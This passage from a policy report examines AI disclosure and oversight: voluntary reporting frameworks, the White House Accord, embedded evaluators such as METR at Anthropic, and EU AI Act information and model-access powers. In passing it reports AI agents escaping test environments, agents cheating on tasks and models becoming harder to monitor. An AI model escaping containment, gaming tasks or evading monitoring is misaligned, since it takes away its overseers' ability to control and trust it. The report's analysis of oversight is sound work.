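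*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) covers the first reporting cycle. It draws on all 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, 110 responses to a survey of the AI community, and interviews with some of the people who designed or used the framework. Nine reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

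Writing a report helped some companies clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps and combine scattered policies. Companies can gain these benefits even if nobody reads the report, which is a point in favour of voluntary schemes. Companies also hoped to win public trust, attract staff and influence future rules. Some small developers used long lists of the standards they followed to look more mature than their size suggested, and others mixed promotional material into their answers.

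Readers had trouble using the reports. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one described specific models, and ten did some of both. Some wrote as developers and others as companies using someone else's AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to documents that companies can change later.

The answers also contained few checkable facts. Companies described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The framework was partly responsible, because many questions only asked whether an organisation did something, so a company could answer a question about privacy by saying it had a privacy policy.

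Bogen and colleagues noticed that larger, more closely scrutinized companies didn't give more detailed answers. Some foundation model developers wrote at length about governance but were vague about how their policies work in practice, and others gave short answers with links to their own documents. Companies under the most public pressure, with the most staff to respond, may therefore say less in a shared format and direct readers to material they control. A system card can contain far more information than a Hiroshima report, but each company designs its own, so readers still can't compare the answers directly.

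Participation didn't unravel toward full disclosure either. The OECD published 19 reports in early May 2025 and received only five more by late November. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework submitted a report, though they must have known about it. Most developers and AI-using companies in a separate group of official partners did report. But about half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework only in general terms, and a buyer who barely knows about the reports won't notice that a company hasn't written one.

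This is weak evidence against the unravelling argument, because Grossman and Milgrom assumed verifiable facts that buyers can rank, and the framework didn't provide such facts. It is better evidence about what companies do when they set the terms of their own disclosure. They describe their procedures, partly because doing so is useful to them, but seldom volunteer a number that could make them look worse than a competitor.

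Bogen and colleagues suggest asking for some quantitative results, stating which parts of a report outsiders have audited, and having governments and large customers consider the reports when they choose suppliers. The last suggestion would make it costly for companies to stay silent, as the theory requires. But the companies have to agree to such changes. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and met objections to their proposal to score or rank the reports. Some of these objections may reflect fair doubts about scoring very different organisations on one scale. However, the more clearly a framework exposes weak practices, the more reason it gives companies with weak practices to stay out, and a voluntary framework allows them to.

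## Whether outside testing and voluntary access can replace a mandate

Claim 4 was that no other source can replace the evidence developers withhold. Supporters of voluntary governance disagree because they think companies, outside testers and governments can agree on enough access without a law. The US federal government has taken that approach. Several such agreements began in autumn 2026, so there is now some evidence of what they provide.

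### The case for voluntary governance

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

One advantage of voluntary access is that it can start sooner than a mandate. Anthropic and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, and by mid-October Anthropic had outside evaluators working in its offices. The EU's rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027.

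Voluntary arrangements are also easier to change. An evaluator who discovers halfway through a project that it needs different data can ask for them, while a legislature would have to amend a statute. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour disclosure requirements, warn that policymakers' early choices can constrain later policy for a long time. A law that named today's benchmarks could force companies to keep reporting results on them after they had stopped being informative.

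Voluntary access may also get evaluators more expert help, which matters because few people outside the companies know how to test the most capable models. A company may assign its best staff to help evaluators it has invited, but leave its lawyers to answer a legal demand.

The last argument is that rules entrench large firms. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on compliance, and one with $10 million spends half. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by exempting small companies, as California does by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's compute threshold has no such exemption, though few small companies can afford to train a model that exceeds it.

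Voluntary schemes can favour large firms as well, particularly if those firms write the standards.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent voluntary scheme. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed it, along with OpenAI's president. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document commits companies to four layers of control:

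- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems

On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the board committees "will aim to" meet by the January date to review compliance.

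These commitments are more concrete than those most companies had made before. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that seven of twelve companies' safety frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors, so an internal checking team would be new for some. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. A company could therefore keep every promise in the Accord without outsiders learning anything about its models.

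The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to set standards, which gives six of the industry's largest firms the first chance to define good practice.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that missed the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly White House, but no fine. The signatories left room for a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

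### Testing released models

Outsiders need the least cooperation from developers to test models that are already on sale. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of how often different companies' AI agents cheat on tasks. Buyers can use such a comparison directly, and it can cover a company like xAI that publishes almost nothing about its own tests. Because one organisation tests every model the same way, the results are easier to compare than those in system cards.

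A developer can end public testing by withdrawing a model or closing the tester's account, and outsiders cannot test models it keeps in-house. Public testing substitutes well for a developer's own bias results but poorly for its records.

### Government testing by agreement

Government institutes can get models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Trump administration early versions of their models so that officials could assess their capabilities and security. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will lead the evaluations. This access could give officials the evidence they most need for judging dangerous abilities while the company can still delay the release.

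The public learns much less. A June executive order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In September a coalition of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell which models the government may test or what a company may withhold.

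Either side can also end a voluntary arrangement. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview but reportedly didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. A new government can lose interest too, and it can even undo a mandate. President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. A statutory requirement would have been harder to remove because Congress would have had to repeal it.

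### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers traditionally received a model and a set time to test it. OpenAI has let independent evaluators test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities such as cyberattacks and deception.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff, including company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about a few subjects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

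Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it instead gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. If this works, the public gets a trustworthy judgement without the sensitive details.

Most evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* places SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in this tier. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore stop the evaluator from publishing in one of the areas where officials most need independent evidence.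 The company says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes Apollo's terms.

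| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo establishes it independently | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
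| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to explain the limits | Can publicly dispute redactions | Can explain how they affect its conclusions | Can report which requests OpenAI refused |

Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, but it can publish results only on released models. Its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee might therefore learn of a dangerous ability that appears only in an internal model while the public does not, and neither does the government unless another rule requires disclosure to it.

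Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes critics who see the November terms as a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

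The blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Political pressure probably also contributed to OpenAI's decision. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, and OpenAI had promised independent assessments in the Accord before it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Some voluntary access may therefore depend on companies expecting a law if they refuse.

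Relying on voluntary access may also compromise evaluators' independence. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR. But METR still needs developers to grant it access. Adan and colleagues cite research on how scholars who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

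### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best test of voluntary access so far is a separate METR project that began before the October arrangement. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress leaves less time to find dangers and build safeguards.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied almost entirely on evidence that Anthropic held and that testing a model would not have produced.

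METR's main public measurement used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's score on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the underlying pace hadn't changed, apart from a one-time jump with Mythos. The scores of newer in-house models made that argument much harder to defend.

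Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two, according to Brinsa. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall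 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but it would have led readers to think the question more settled than the company did. That is a milder fault than publishing a false figure. It still mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

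This is evidence against claim 4. An outside organisation obtained the company's private estimates without a legal mandate, compared them with its public ones and published the discrepancy. Anthropic had also tolerated unfavourable reviews before. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed.

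### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim, which was to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published its highest-level conclusions.

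Readers can check only part of the argument. The published confidence interval for the 1.9 figure, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. According to Brinsa, other reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have sped up. METR's confidence in "about twice" therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't see, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

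The redactions also covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power or data. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next year, but it had changed its mind several times as new details arrived. Officials who want to know whether progress will speed up further need this analysis most, and outside experts can't check it for mistakes.

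Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and so worsen the risk that worries METR. The argument is serious, and METR (2025) accepted a similar one in an earlier review of a report on sabotage by AI models, when it judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

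But McCandlish's argument against publishing the evidence applies much less to reporting it confidentially to a regulator, because rivals wouldn't learn the details unless the regulator leaked them. An official with both versions of the August report could have seen the difference between them without METR's help. Thezvi suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, which would mean that access no longer depended on the company's permission.

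The episode also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic invited METR, agreed on the scope of the interviews and decided which requests to grant. It was preparing to go public at the time, and investors may welcome news that a company's models are improving twice as fast. A company might be less willing to let evaluators publish evidence that its safeguards fail.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers also gave METR access to their best in-house models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise regularly, whether or not the companies release new models. Each company approved what non-public information about it METR could disclose. Voluntary assessment can therefore cover more than one developer and include in-house models, but the companies still control what the public sees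 and can decline to take part next time.

### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

Employees and courts can reveal information that a company hasn't agreed to release. An employee may know that a published report omits a test the company ran, which even an embedded assessor might miss without knowing what to ask. Assessors could in principle make whistleblowing safer, because employees could raise concerns with someone already entitled to hear confidential information.

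Under OpenAI's terms, if an employee it hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. The rule protects the company's secrets, but an employee who fears retaliation probably won't use a channel that alerts the employer.

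A company can also fire people who object. OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared it was abandoning its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. This doesn't prove that OpenAI fired them for their views, but the dismissals removed someone who knew what evaluators needed. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make speaking out less risky, though it can't ensure that anyone does.

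Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents. In US civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number is an allegation, which California could try to prove through discovery.

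Legal discovery is compulsory, so it hardly supports the view that voluntary arrangements are enough. It also starts only after someone has grounds to sue, which is often after the harm has occurred. The parties can settle before the documents become public, and a judge can order that the documents stay confidential.

### A safe harbour for outside evaluators

Some researchers propose a smaller legal change that would protect outside testers without requiring developers to disclose anything. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which led Longpre and colleagues to call for a "safe harbour" in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for third-party evaluators, as a way to learn more than developers disclose. Reuel and colleagues use the term differently, to mean protection for developers who report in good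 faith.

Testers often need to do things that a developer's terms of service prohibit, such as trying to get a model to produce harmful material. The developer could close their accounts or threaten to sue. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from liability if they acted in good faith and followed certain rules, such as reporting serious flaws to the developer before publishing them. A broader version would also stop the developer from closing testers' accounts in retaliation.

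Suppose a university team finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to people who write in a particular dialect. Today, the team might keep quiet to avoid losing its account, which it also needs for other research. With the broader protection, it could publish and keep testing. Public testing would then depend less on the developer's goodwill, and little would change for developers that already welcome outside research.

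A safe harbour protects people who already have access to a model. It doesn't provide access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards, more time to test before release, or the computing power to run large tests. It also gives testers no right to see internal test results, energy data or labellers' contracts. A safe harbour would have made almost no difference to METR's assessment of Anthropic, because METR needed the company's internal scores, compute figures and staff interviews, and no law prevented METR from analysing them once Anthropic had shared them.

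## Reporting and access duties in the European Union

METR could study Anthropic's acceleration only because Anthropic agreed to it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report to a regulator, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand further documents and access to the models themselves. The first four months of these powers offer some early evidence on claim 5, that compulsion would supply the missing evidence in a form people can use.

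### What developers must report

In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The table lists the documents a provider has to produce, roughly in the order they are required.

| Document | Who has to produce it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Providers of models with systemic risk | The Commission |
| Technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
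| Documentation for downstream firms | Providers of general-purpose models | Firms that build products on the model |
| Summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | Everyone |
| Incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Safety framework and model reports | Providers of models with systemic risk that follow the Code of Practice | The AI Office in full, and sometimes the public in summary |

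A notification can reach the European Commission before training starts, so officials may know about a model long before customers do. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include test results. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold, and raising it would mean fewer companies have to notify.

Article 53 requires providers to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the architecture, the sources of the training data, the computing power and the known or estimated energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk must add details of their evaluation methods and red-teaming. For a new model, an official could ask for the kind of energy figure that Epoch AI had to estimate for Grok 4. The list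 omits the data centre's location and the pay of data labellers, which are two of the facts that outsiders find hardest to establish.

According to the European Commission's guidance, providers don't have to send this documentation to anyone until an authority asks for it. Until then, a provider could have poor records, or none, without officials noticing. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both the technical documentation and the documentation for downstream firms.

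Downstream firms get a shorter document that need not include test results. A firm that thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. According to the legal commentary on Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can lead the office to open an inquiry.

The summary of training content is the only document in the table that every provider must publish. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary covers the types of data, descriptions of public and private datasets, a list of the large public ones and the removal of illegal content. The Commission designed it largely to help copyright holders find out whether a company used their work. It is less useful for judging danger, because knowing that a company used a large public web crawl doesn't reveal how much material on dangerous biology the company filtered out.

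By August 2026, a year after this duty began to apply, many developers had published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of them may not be late, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* notes.

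### Incident reports

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to file a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases.

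OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the AI Office after their models broke out of test environments in the summer, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. But she told journalists in Lisbon in November that the reports hadn't given the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. One reason she gave was that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

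A disclosure duty can't make a company report what it doesn't know. If a company's monitoring misses an agent that gets into someone else's server, its incident reports will omit the intrusion even if the company reports honestly. Fixing this requires a duty to monitor, which falls under Article 55's general requirement to assess and reduce risk.

### Frameworks and model reports

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires the most detailed safety reports. A company that signs the chapter must finish its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

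The company must also give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. Under the Code, this report is for the regulator and is separate from the system card that the company publishes. The report describes the model, the company's risk assessments and evaluations, and the safeguards in place, and it includes any reports from outside evaluators. The company must explain in it why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. A company that can't finish in time may deliver an interim version and complete the report up to 15 business days later.

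The public gets less. Companies have to publish summaries of the framework and model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A hospital choosing a product might therefore learn no more than it does now, even if every company complied.

Companies must give the AI Office each new version of their framework. Its staff can then compare versions to look for silent revisions like those Zhu found, without relying on the company's list of changes.

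The Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still meet the Act's duties but can show compliance in another way, so its reports may be harder to compare with those of its rivals.

Each of these documents is the provider's own account. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three European non-profits, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can use its newer powers to verify such claims.

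### Demanding more information

The AI Office usually starts with "technical compliance dialogues," which the European Commission calls its first tool of choice and says it has held with providers since 2025. The Commission may use its formal powers if the dialogues aren't enough.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information requested, the deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.

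The AI Office can use this power to get evidence that testing a model can't provide. In the earlier example, a company runs five uplift studies and publishes only the four reassuring ones. The AI Office could ask for a list of every uplift study on the model, with the results. If the company left out the fifth, it would risk a fine for an incomplete answer, even if the model later proved safe. Officials could then treat silence about a test as suspicious, but buyers couldn't, since they don't see the answers.

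Officials would still need a way to discover the omission. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel that the AI Office has opened for people working with providers to report possible violations. Such a tip is more useful if officials have requested a full list, because an employee who knows about the fifth study can show that the company's answer was incomplete.

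The Commission can also order a provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it opens formal proceedings, it can use interim measures to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

Under Article 101, a company can be fined for refusing information or access as well as for breaking the Act's safety rules. Fines can reach 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with €100 million.

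### Access to the model

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so if the documents it has obtained are insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out how these evaluations work.

Under Article 2 of that regulation, the Commission issues a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and a deadline. The decision can also set minimum speeds and capacity. Without them, a provider could grant access through a connection too slow for a large test.

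The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- the interface through which customers' software uses the model
- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that runs the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it.

The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and for more. Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

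The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of its testers' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the provider could read the testers' prompts, work out what the officials suspected and prepare its defence, or train the next version of the model to pass the same tests.

An official who relies on a provider's report is in a much weaker position than one who can test the model. If the provider tested its model only with safeguards on, the official can ask how it ran the test but can't see what the safeguards blocked. With the access described in Article 2, the AI Office could run the same questions on a version without safeguards and write new ones the provider has never seen.

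On paper, this access is also broader than what companies have granted voluntarily. Anthropic's terms deny METR access to model architecture, and ENISA received Mythos 5 but not the newer 5.1. To defend similar limits against a Commission decision, a provider would have to argue that the evaluation didn't need the excluded material.

Yet the regulation covers elements of the model and doesn't give inspectors unrestricted access to the company's files. Officials who want records of past tests have to use Article 91. Mondaq's commentary describes a separate power to inspect premises and interview people, but it applies to AI systems rather than models. The AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it could probably use this power on a company that offers a chatbot built on its own model.

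When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. This protects against evaluators who depend on the companies they test, but it could also rule out some of the most experienced testers, since many of them learned their skills by working with those companies. The regulation doesn't ban experts with such ties outright, and the Commission can instead draw on the 60 independent experts of the Act's Scientific Panel.

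The AI Office has had less time to settle standards for evaluators that the companies hire themselves. In June it was still looking for participants for a workshop on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

### The first requests

The AI Office first used Article 91 in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on the 26th. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend, quoted in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

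One of the two sets of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Some developers didn't get these questions because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

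The other set, on copyright and training data, went to developers that hadn't published the required summary or hadn't answered informal questions. Euractiv and Mondaq put the number of companies in this set at more than 30, but that is probably the total for both sets. The Commission gave more than 30 as the overall number, and Virkkunen later spoke of about ten companies in the safety set and about 20 in the copyright set (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

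Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. This wider coverage is a clear advantage over the voluntary schemes, since the White House Accord covers only six US companies.

It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes the same rule for simple requests about AI systems, but calls requests to model providers binding. Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to answer, but that the Commission must send another request before it can fine them for not answering.

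Answers appear to have been compulsory under the Act. Article 91 requires providers to supply the requested information, and Article 101 lists failure to do so as grounds for a fine. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that requests for information "will become mandatory" in August (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission's public statements leave open whether it would fine a company for ignoring the first letter. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied, so the Commission has not yet needed to decide this for the safety set.

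### Follow-up questions and possible investigations

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, according to ECO. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission approached the companies in October. According to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

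In early December, with the answers still under review, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". So the AI Office hasn't yet used its access powers on the two companies, and ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 came from Anthropic's offer rather than an Article 92 decision. The plan to open formal investigations suggests the answers, or the earlier reports, gave officials something to pursue, but the public can't see what.

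The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which could limit what the investigations achieve, since both companies' incidents happened during tests. Legal experts therefore doubted in October that the Act applied (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

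The text gives each side some support. The exemption for research is broad, but Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". The Commission has said that these duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run. If the companies' reading prevails, officials will have the least power over what happens inside a lab before release, when developers hold the most evidence that nobody else can get.

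### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its new powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to the European Parliament. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. If about ten companies received the safety questions, that is fewer than four people per company, while METR has six people at Anthropic alone. The office's staff also have other work, such as assessing the companies' frameworks and model reports.

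Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a non-profit that also signed November's open letter, considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the office still needs staff who can decide what to ask for and notice when an answer is incomplete.

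The AI Office also needs equipment. In September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, so that it would not have to rely solely on providers' statements (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Until these environments are ready, the Office will have difficulty using its strongest powers, because a company could reasonably object to handing over a model's weights if officials had nowhere safe to keep them.

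## US state laws and proposed national ones

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable AI models. These laws require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report certain risks and incidents to a state agency, and avoid misleading statements about any of these. None of them lets officials run a company's model themselves, as the European Commission can. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, so there is nearly a year of experience to judge it by.

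### The three laws compared

The table follows the statutory text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). For California, it relies mainly on summaries by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) and the National Law Review.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
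|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
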